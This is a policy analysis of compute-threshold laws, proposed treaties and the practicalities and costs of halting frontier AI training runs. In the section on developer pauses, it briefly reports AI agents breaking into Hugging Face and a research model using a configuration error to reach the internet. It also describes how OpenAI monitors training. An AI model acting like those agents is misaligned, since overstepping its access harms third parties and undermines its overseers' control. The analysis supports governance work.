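A law about general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm needs a simple test of which models it covers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available first filter. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage if people misuse them or rely on them too heavily. A developer can easily count the operations used in training and estimate the total before training begins, because it has to plan how many chips to use. Outsiders such as cloud companies can also check the figure.

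Compute is fairly hard to manipulate as well. With the same methods, less compute produces a weaker model, whereas a developer can often change a model's score on one test without changing much else about it. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies.

The most useful of these features for intervention is that the figure is available early. Tests of a model's abilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists, and the number of users is known only after release. Heim and Koessler therefore propose two stages. A developer that passes the threshold would have to notify the regulator and test its model, and the test results would determine which safeguards the model needs. Other regulators already use simple measures this way. EU law, for example, requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million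 monthly users.

### American orders and state laws

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about ongoing or planned training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. They also had to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. The standard run's 100,000 H100s would have been just below that limit with 16-bit numbers, at 9.9 × 10¹⁹, and well above it with 8-bit numbers, at about twice that rate.

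The order required reports but gave officials no power to halt a training run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A month later, xAI released Grok 3, the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP according to estimates in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Before training began, the developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft, and the ability to shut everything down, including the training run. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He questioned whether the law should be based on cost and computation or should "evaluate the system's actual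 risks regardless of these factors", as quoted in Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops the cost test for individual models. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. The legislature recognised that the threshold might not stay adequate. Its findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

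The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, after an amendment that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. Its present text closely follows California's law and uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use enough compute to meet the threshold, so the developer of the standard run would qualify on the first day of training.

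Few of the duties begin that early. The public report on a model is due by its release. Large developers must give a state office summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. They must also file a disclosure statement before developing a frontier model in New York, but the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and need not list training runs. The state would therefore know which companies train frontier models, but not necessarily that a particular run had started.

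The penalties are also small compared with the cost of a run, which is $1 million every five hours for the standard run. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois has adopted a similar law. It also takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

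### A federal bill with a power to halt development

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model. The secretary would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident would also have to be of a kind the bill lists, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

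The secretary could issue a provisional order stopping a training run for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify that order. A final order would require a full written finding and last 90 days, and it could be renewed only on new findings. Without a renewal, the two orders could stop a run for at most 135 days. They would also bind affiliated companies and cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, which would make it harder to continue the project under another name.

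The secretary might lack the information needed to use this power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill includes no power to demand documents or compel testimony. Only the independent organisations that assess the largest developers (about five companies) would have to refer dangers to the secretary.

It is also unclear when the secretary could first use this power. The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and, unlike New York's law, does not mention how much compute a developer intends to use. On a strict reading, the secretary could not stop the standard run until about day 33. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

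### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of exceeding this threshold or learning that the model will exceed it. It must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The developer can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of users.

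The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require measures to reduce risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, nearly twice the rent for the standard run.

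These powers are much less clear during training. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) reproduces the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. The notification rule implies that some duties begin before release, but the power to keep a model off the market is not a power to stop its training. The Commission also has little power over a developer that trains a model outside Europe and never offers it there.

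| Law or proposal | Threshold | When the main duties begin | Power to halt a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶ operations | Before training, once planned | None |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Before training | Developer must be able to stop; court injunction |
| SB 53, California | 10²⁶ operations | Mostly at release | No express power |
| RAISE Act, New York | 10²⁶ operations | Mostly at release, with a company filing earlier | No express power |
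| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of knowing the run will pass the line | No express power; can restrict sales |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | On a strict reading, after the run passes the line | Emergency order |

### When a run passes each line

Each day, the standard run performs about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and costs $4.8 million. The table shows when it would cross each threshold on the usual cluster and on one ten times as large, assuming the same utilisation.

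| Line | 100,000 H100s | 1,000,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 days | 8 hours |
| $100 million | 21 days | 2 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 33 days | 3 days |
| End of the run | 167 days | 17 days |

A duty that began only at 10²⁶ FLOP would still leave more than four months to act on the smaller cluster, but less than two weeks on the larger one. Under the European rule, if a developer waited until its run had passed 10²⁵ FLOP and then used the full two-week notification period, the Commission would learn of the run about 150 days before it ended on the smaller cluster, but only two or three days before it ended on the larger one. A duty based on the planned size of a run avoids this problem because the developer knows the plan before the run starts.

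Many important training runs may never pass the threshold in the American state laws. According to Sam McCandlish, most of the Claude models of 2026 stayed below it, so they would not count as frontier models under those laws. The EU's lower threshold would probably cover more of them.

### Dollars compared with operations

SB 1047 covered a model only if its training used more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost more than $100 million. At the standard case's price and utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $160 million, so a model that exceeded the compute threshold would also have exceeded the cost threshold. Across the prices and utilisation rates in the earlier cost table, the cost ranges from about $105 million to $560 million. Heim and Koessler's rough estimate, which used an optimistic rental price, was only $70 million. If that estimate was right, a developer could have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP without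 the bill covering its model.

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold gradually reaches companies with less money. A fixed dollar threshold keeps small developers out of scope, but it also exempts larger and larger runs. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the performance of AI chips per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from $160 million to $100 million in about 17 months, after which a run would need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to exceed the $100 million threshold.

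A dollar threshold also needs a definition of cost, since the same run costs much less on a developer's own chips than at the rental price. New York's original bill, which had the same double test as SB 1047, based cost on average published cloud prices at the start of training, according to the New York State Senate text. Owning chips or negotiating a discount therefore doesn't change the calculated cost. But a developer that uses its chips inefficiently still reaches the threshold after fewer useful operations.

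*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute, with either one enough to trigger the law, because a developer can substitute spending for compute, or compute for spending. For example, it can pay people to write data, which is expensive but takes no compute, or generate the data by machine, which is cheap but takes a great deal of compute. Each measure can also expose errors in the other. A developer that buys services from another AI company may not know how much compute they took, but the invoice shows what they cost. SB 1047 allowed developers to avoid coverage through such substitution, because staying below just one of its thresholds was enough.

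Current laws use dollars mainly to measure the size of the company. Under the revenue test in California and New York, a company with ample capital but little revenue avoids the heavier duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out this problem in an earlier federal draft and gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, which investors had valued at $32 billion. The FRONTIER Act would lower the revenue test to $50 million over three years and add a spending test of $1 billion for AI development, with a higher tier at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The $3.6 billion to $8.4 billion of research compute behind the standard run would meet the lower spending test but would not, by itself, meet the higher one.

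### What developers must count

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training compute, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that developers fine-tune models too often to recalculate the total each time. The rise of reinforcement learning has weakened the argument that fine-tuning adds little. For Reflection's Beam, counting only pre-training would have missed most of the training compute.

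Most lawmakers have chosen to count more than the compute used in the original training run. California's law also counts any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes (Orrick, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's law and the FRONTIER Act use nearly the same wording. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

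Casper and colleagues would go further and count everything a developer spends on computing to create a model, including versions it discards and any "teacher" model whose outputs it trains on. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost left out its teacher. If the law left out such costs, developers would have a reason to move as much work as possible into the exempt activities.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed leaving discarded versions and repeated calculations out of the count. Repeated calculations alone can push a model over a threshold. If a run nominally takes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP but repeated work raises the total by half, the chips perform 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the American threshold.

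Casper and colleagues propose two main exemptions. Developers could leave out the compute behind models and data that others have released openly, because it is often impossible to trace and anyone can use the results. The exemption would not cover material the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-trained model and finish it without counting the compute already used. Developers could also exclude work that only reduces risk, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the law did not discourage such work. Developers would have to justify each exemption and estimate in an itemised report that auditors could check.

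General research is harder to assign to a particular model, and Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity will remain. Final training runs used only a small part of research compute at the companies Denain and Wu studied, so a rule that counted all the experiments could multiply a model's total compute several times.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

When the EU adopted its threshold in 2024, only a handful of models were above it and none was known to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its low and high scenarios were about 10 and 80 models for 2027, and 61 and 528 for 2030. Epoch AI counted models that share a pre-training run as one, so a law that treats each released version separately would cover more models.

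*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives similar median forecasts for the end of 2028, with 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶. Both forecasts may be too high for the 10²⁶ threshold. Epoch AI assumed that the compute of the largest runs would keep growing 4.6-fold a year, and McCandlish's statement suggests that at least one leading developer has relied much less on larger runs.

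A regulator's workload depends more on the number of companies than on the number of models, since one company may train many models under the same safety framework. A threshold that moved with the frontier would also keep the number of models manageable. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest run to date, Epoch AI's median projection implies that only 11 new models would exceed it in 2030. But developers starting a run could not be sure that their model would still be above the threshold when they finished.

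Heim and Koessler expect regulators to adjust thresholds, sometimes up and sometimes down. Better training methods are a reason to lower a threshold, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute. Reasons to raise it include evidence that the models above it are harmless, and cheaper computing that subjects many small developers to the rules. The European Commission can amend its threshold in either direction. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the American threshold but not lower it. A federal bill from 2025 would require Congress to approve any change, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

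### Whether compute predicts risk

Sara Hooker, then head of the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argued in a 2024 essay that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). She concluded that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. Cohere makes two separate objections in its policy primer, which draws on her essay. The company develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in where the law draws the line.

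One objection is that compute does not determine capability. Cleaner data, better model designs and improvements after pre-training can all produce a more capable model without a larger run. One of Cohere's examples is Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon-180B with 8 billion parameters to Falcon's 180 billion. The difference in compute was smaller than the difference in parameters, because Meta trained the Llama model on about 15 trillion tokens. That implies roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a fifth of Falcon's total. The example still supports Cohere's point, since the better model used much less compute and appeared only seven months later.

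The other objection is that capability does not determine risk. A model that is harmless when it searches a historical archive may be dangerous when it summarises patients' notes. Training on toxic data can make even a small model harmful, and safety training can make a large model less harmful. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage alone, whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a live wire. It also warns that developers may design models to stay just below the threshold, and that attention to hypothetical dangers may divert resources from addressing existing harms such as bias and misinformation.

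Heim and Koessler accept much of this criticism. They too call compute a very crude proxy for risk, because compute correlates imperfectly with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. They reply that a first filter can be crude if its consequences are light and closer examination follows. They also agree that most AI rules, including those on bias and privacy, should not depend on training compute.

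*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to require expensive safety tests for every new model, which large companies could afford and start-ups could not. It supports using compute to decide which models to test, on the grounds that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, but it fits the Claude models of 2026 less well.

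Existing thresholds also ignore the compute used for inference, or running a model. *Beyond Training* finds that none of the threshold laws it compares places any obligation on inference. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra inference could make a model below a threshold as powerful as one above it. This effect has limits, since a weak model may be unable to make good use of very large amounts of extra compute. A threshold that combined training and inference compute would be difficult to apply, because the same model could be above or below it depending on how someone used it.

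Researchers still disagree about compute thresholds. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support well-designed thresholds, some reject them, and others would use them only alongside measures closer to actual risk. Whether a threshold is appropriate also depends on what it triggers. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, making its developer file a report does little harm, but halting the standard run would leave 100,000 chips idle. An order to halt training therefore needs evidence of danger beyond the size of the run, and that evidence is hardest to get before the model is complete.

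## Stopping a training run

The argument for acting during training depends on someone being able to stop a run and make the stop last. Stopping the chips is the easier part, because large runs already stop and restart every few hours. It is harder to keep the developer or a rival from finishing an equivalent model later.

Stopping a training run can mean preventing it, pausing it or ending it for good. Preventing a run means keeping it from starting, for example by withholding chips or a licence. Pausing it halts the computation, but the developer can resume from a checkpoint. Ending it for good means that nobody completes that model, either from a checkpoint or by repeating the work, for as long as the danger lasts.

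### Who could act

| Who | Prevent | Pause | End for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can decide not to start | Can stop the job | Can delete the checkpoints, but rivals may train an equivalent model |
| Cloud company | Can refuse the customer | Can switch off rented chips | Only if the customer has no other copy or no other supplier |
| Chip supplier | Can refuse to sell | Only if the chips have a remote off switch | No |
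| Power supplier | Can refuse a connection | Can cut the power, unless the site generates its own | No |
| Government of the country where the site stands | Can require a licence | Can order any of the above to act | Only within its reach |
| Rival government | Can restrict exports of chips | Can sabotage or attack the site | Only by destroying a great deal, or by repeated attacks |

Companies hold most of the practical means of stopping a training run. The suppliers that rent hardware to OpenAI and Anthropic could cut them off, but SpaceX, for example, would lose the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic pays it. A chip maker has little control after delivery unless the chips contain a kill switch, which would let someone disable them remotely. Four of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* include kill switches.

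Governments have the best claim to the authority to halt a training run, but neither the EU's AI Act nor the American state laws explicitly give officials that power. For now, a government would have to rely on the developer's cooperation or on laws written for other purposes.

### Why a pause is technically routine

Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of pre-training, or one about every 2.8 hours. Of these, 47 were planned, for example to update software or change the dataset. The other 419 were unexpected, and about 78% of them had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Automated systems restarted the run in nearly every case, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

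Operators also interrupt runs for reasons unrelated to the model. *TrainMover* (2024) lists security patches, server reassignment, and power and heat management. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), the Chinese company ByteDance ran 9,600 chips for three months and spent 97% of that time on effective training despite 38,236 explicit failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) shows that the company's monitoring finds most common hardware and network faults within a minute, whereas the standard software waits about ten minutes before reporting many of them.

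According to a summary of a talk on Llama 4 from @Scale, an engineering conference series, training on 100,000 chips takes longer to start and loses more time to failures than training on smaller clusters. If a developer were ordered to pause a run that large, training would therefore resume somewhat later than the date the order ended.

The amount of work lost in a sudden stop depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* models the choice as follows:

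share of time lost = c ÷ t + (g × λ × t) ÷ 2

Here c is the time needed to save a checkpoint, t is the time between checkpoints, g is the number of chips and λ is the failure rate per chip. The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the time spent repeating work after failures. The loss is smallest when t = √(2c ÷ gλ). At Epoch AI's example rate of one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips fails twice an hour. If saving a checkpoint takes five seconds, the developer should save one about every two minutes. An unannounced power cut would then destroy about a minute of work on average, worth less than $4,000 at the standard rental price. The developer could save a checkpoint just before a planned pause and lose almost nothing.

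Stopping a training run abruptly can strain the power grid. Meta found that when tens of thousands of chips start, stop or wait at once, a data centre's power use can swing by tens of megawatts. The standard run's cluster uses about 150 megawatts, so an official who wants to halt the run should normally let the operator reduce the load gradually.

### What a pause costs

The standard run's 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, whether or not they are in use. The table shows the cost of leaving them idle.

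| Length of halt | Cost of idle chips | Share of the run's $802 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $200,000 | 0.02% |
| 14 days | $67 million | 8% |
| 30 days | $144 million | 18% |
| 135 days | $648 million | 81% |
| 1 year | $1.75 billion | 218% |

A 135-day halt is the longest that the FRONTIER Act would allow without a renewed order.

A developer that owns its chips loses less. Under the earlier assumptions, the cluster falls in value by about $2.6 million a day, or $77 million in 30 days, and the owner saves about $7 million on electricity.

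The cost also depends on what the order covers. If it stops only one run, the developer can use the chips for experiments or to serve customers, and the direct loss may be small. An order that shuts the whole site also interrupts that other work. Outsiders who cannot tell what the chips are doing can verify a site shutdown most easily, but it is also the most expensive kind of halt.

A late release may cost a leading company more than the rent on its idle chips. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $17 billion, or about $5.5 billion every 30 days. If a month's delay cost such a company 3% of one month's revenue, the loss would exceed the $144 million in rent.

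### What a stop leaves behind

A halted run leaves a checkpoint that is easy to move. Reflection's Beam checkpoints were 7.7 terabytes each, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer one in under two hours. If a government halted the standard run on day 90, a developer with a copy abroad would need another 77 days to finish it on a similar cluster, or about 39 days on one twice the size. To keep the run from resuming, officials must therefore secure every copy of the checkpoint or control every cluster large enough to continue from it.

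The checkpoint may also be a capable model already. Halfway through, the standard run has used 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, two and a half times the threshold in the American state laws. The developer would still have work to do before releasing it. Meta, for example, finished Llama 3's pre-training by gradually reducing the parameter adjustments to zero, and then did several rounds of post-training. These steps can take far less compute than the rest of the run, so an order that forbids further pre-training but allows post-training might not keep a dangerous model out of use.

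The developer also keeps the chips and the research, so it can start a different run as soon as the order allows. An order against one named run is therefore weaker than an order against all runs above a certain size.

A pause can change the outcome if the developer uses the time to change the run. Meta adjusted Llama 3's training data several times during pre-training, adding more mathematics and removing material it had found to be low quality. A developer that discovers a dangerous tendency could alter the data, the rewards or the security around the model before continuing.

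### Developers' checks and pauses during training

OpenAI paused training twice in the second half of 2026. The first pause came after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also had early evidence that an unfinished model, Astra, might reach the highest risk level for cyberattacks in its safety policy. In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It wrote that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

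The second pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

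These cases weaken one objection to acting during training, which is that nobody has evidence of danger until the model is finished. In reinforcement learning a model writes code and uses tools, so it can show dangerous behaviour long before release. Pre-training offers less such evidence because the model only predicts text.

OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluation that involves tools, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If a model appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly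 20% to the inference compute it covers.

These checks do not depend on the size of the run. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU's AI Act, relies on legal compute thresholds, but the company's separate Preparedness Framework does not.

Anthropic has moved away from a firm promise to pause. Its earlier Responsible Scaling Policy set capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 and said the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the change as giving up hard commitments and relying on the company's own judgement that benefits exceed risks, though he prefers dropping commitments openly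 to breaking them silently.

People disagree about how binding the old promise was. In the LessWrong discussion *responsible scaling policy v3*, one participant conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it would pause unilaterally. Another replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The April version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls itself a voluntary framework. It provides for published risk reports and outside review, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

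OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop training despite competition. But OpenAI itself chose the length of each pause and the conditions for resuming. Anthropic's revision shows that a company can also withdraw a promise to pause when it wishes.

### Treaties that would cap training

A treaty could make such limits binding on competitors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI an extinction risk. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their agreement would start with the United States and China and extend to as many countries as possible.

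The draft prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of additional training on existing models, because many developers have released weights that nobody can take back. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval. The developer would have to show officials its code, data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree before training began. A technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if it saw worrying capabilities or behaviour.

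The limits are deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3 and Beam each took more than three times the prohibited amount of compute to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues want training to stop well short of danger because nobody can predict a model's exact capabilities from its training compute. They would also restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise let developers build steadily more capable models within the same limit.

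To enforce the limits, governments would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared facility. Clusters of that size or smaller could go unmonitored, but they would need about a week or more to reach the lower limit of 10²² FLOP.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares this draft with three others that set thresholds: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table shows how each draft's thresholds apply to the standard run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s.

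| Proposal | Prohibited above | Licence or monitoring above | Effect on the standard run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Passes the limit after 8 hours |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | Passes the limit after 3 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Total allowed with a licence, but the cluster is too fast |
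| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Allowed with a licence |

The highest proposed limit on the size of a training run is a thousand times the lowest. The lowest would forbid models that companies have already released, while the highest would allow a run twice the size of the largest that Epoch AI knows of. The other four proposals in the comparison focus on verification and set no limit.

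*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also propose limiting processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s respectively. A speed limit on training clusters would guarantee outsiders time to act. The standard run would take at least 579 days at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the peak rate of about 10,000 H100s, and at least 58 days at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A limit on total compute gives no such guarantee, because a larger cluster can reach it sooner.

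Speed matters because the dispute process in Scher and colleagues' draft could take about a week. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, then calls for an inspection, the country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In six days, a million H100s at 35% utilisation could perform 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 180 times the prohibited amount. The draft therefore relies mainly on inspectors already at the site, with special inspections as a supplement.

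Special inspections require consensus on the Executive Council, so either of its first two members could block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, the draft allows both countries to run their own intelligence operations and to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. A country could take these actions as a last resort, on credible evidence of a serious violation, and would have to say publicly what would make it stop. It would not need the Executive Council's approval beforehand, but the Council would review the action.

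Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no political will for such an agreement. They also acknowledge that the agreement would impose costs on industry, give up beneficial AI capabilities and create some tools that an authoritarian government could abuse. Taking all of this together, they consider an unrestricted race more dangerous.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

States might threaten each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

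The argument begins with a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. If the rival succeeds, it may gain overwhelming power, and if it loses control of the system, everyone may suffer. Either outcome could threaten the first state's survival, so it has a strong reason to disrupt the project. Large data centres are difficult to protect against a determined government. If every leading state knows this, none can expect to complete a bid for dominance, so each has a reason to hold back.

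A state trying to disrupt a training run would escalate in steps, starting with espionage. It could then covertly corrupt the run's data or weights so that the finished model performed badly. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants would be more severe, and physical attacks on data centres more severe still. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would achieve the same result. They argue that armed forces want many of the capabilities that would trigger it, and that states would keep working in secret if they could not verify each other's restraint.

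*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar arrangement as a possible default, since states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology. The threat of sabotage alone could be an effective deterrent if it led governments to police their own developers.

Critics dispute whether the threat would be stable. Longterm Wiki's *MAIM (Mutually Assured AI Malfunction)* attributes four main concerns to researchers at three institutes: rivals may not be able to observe each other's projects, the red lines are unclear, attacks may escalate, and the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak.

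The other problems are worse because projects are hard to observe. A rival that waited for proof of what a cluster was doing might miss a run of only a few weeks, so it would be tempted to attack any large enough data centre, perhaps one doing ordinary commercial work.

Red lines are hard to draw because the compute used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do. Nuclear deterrence usually concerns an unmistakable act, the launch of a weapon, but an AI project becomes more dangerous gradually, and two governments may disagree about when it has gone too far.

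Routine failures can also lead to misjudgement. ByteDance's cluster had more than 400 explicit failures a day. A covert attack could pass as one of these, and would then neither deter nor warn the developer. A government on high alert could also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage and retaliate. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* notes that ByteDance detected some hidden failures only through sudden jumps in the training measurements, after the damage had begun.

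The mildest attacks would probably cause the shortest delays. A developer that discovers corrupted weights, for example, can go back to an earlier checkpoint. To delay a project for a year, an attacker might have to destroy billions of dollars' worth of chips and buildings, which the other side could treat as an act of war. Sustained covert corruption is the main exception, since a developer might waste months on a damaged model without knowing why.

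Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states reduce the danger of misreading by making the escalation ladder clear in advance, placing data centres away from cities and being more transparent about what their projects are doing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a later reply to critics, again argues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into lasting dominance, and that the right measures could stabilise the threat. The case is strongest as a prediction, because states may well sabotage each other whatever scholars advise. Deterrence is less convincing as a method of stopping particular training runs, because it depends on inspections and trust, and a treaty is difficult because those are lacking.

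### Sunk costs and competition

The pressure to finish a run grows as it proceeds, because the cost of completing it falls. On day 30 of the standard run, the developer needs another $658 million of computing to obtain the model. By day 150 it needs only $82 million. The developer should base its decision on this remaining cost, not on the money it has already spent. Outsiders are also likely to have the most evidence about the model in the final weeks, so the developer will have the most reason to resist an order when the case for it is strongest. A pause is easier to accept than an order to abandon the model, because the developer keeps the work it has done, which amounts to $720 million by day 150.

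Competition adds to the pressure against stopping a run. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A 30-day halt across the United States would use about a seventh of that lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that a unilateral American halt might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by both countries without wider enforcement might gain a couple of years. If only one American company stopped, its domestic rivals would probably overtake it much sooner.

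On these estimates, a single government could achieve only a limited amount by halting training, but a national halt could still be useful. Six months might be enough to secure a model's weights, repair a faulty monitoring system or negotiate with another government. It is unlikely to be enough if addressing the danger requires a scientific breakthrough in controlling AI. Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that they favoured slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

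### False alarms

Stopping a run for an hour takes much less evidence to justify than stopping it for months. If a warning system stopped the standard run for an hour every day without good reason, it would cost $200,000 a day, or about 4% of the computing budget. A developer might accept that in exchange for quick reactions to real dangers.

A mistaken 30-day halt would waste $144 million in idle chips. If a government believes the halt would prevent an incident causing $1 billion in damage, the amount named in the FRONTIER Act, the halt is worth that loss when the incident would otherwise have more than about a 14% chance of happening. For an incident causing $100 billion in damage, the threshold is about 0.14%. The threshold is higher if the halt also delays a useful product or if the developer can simply resume afterwards.

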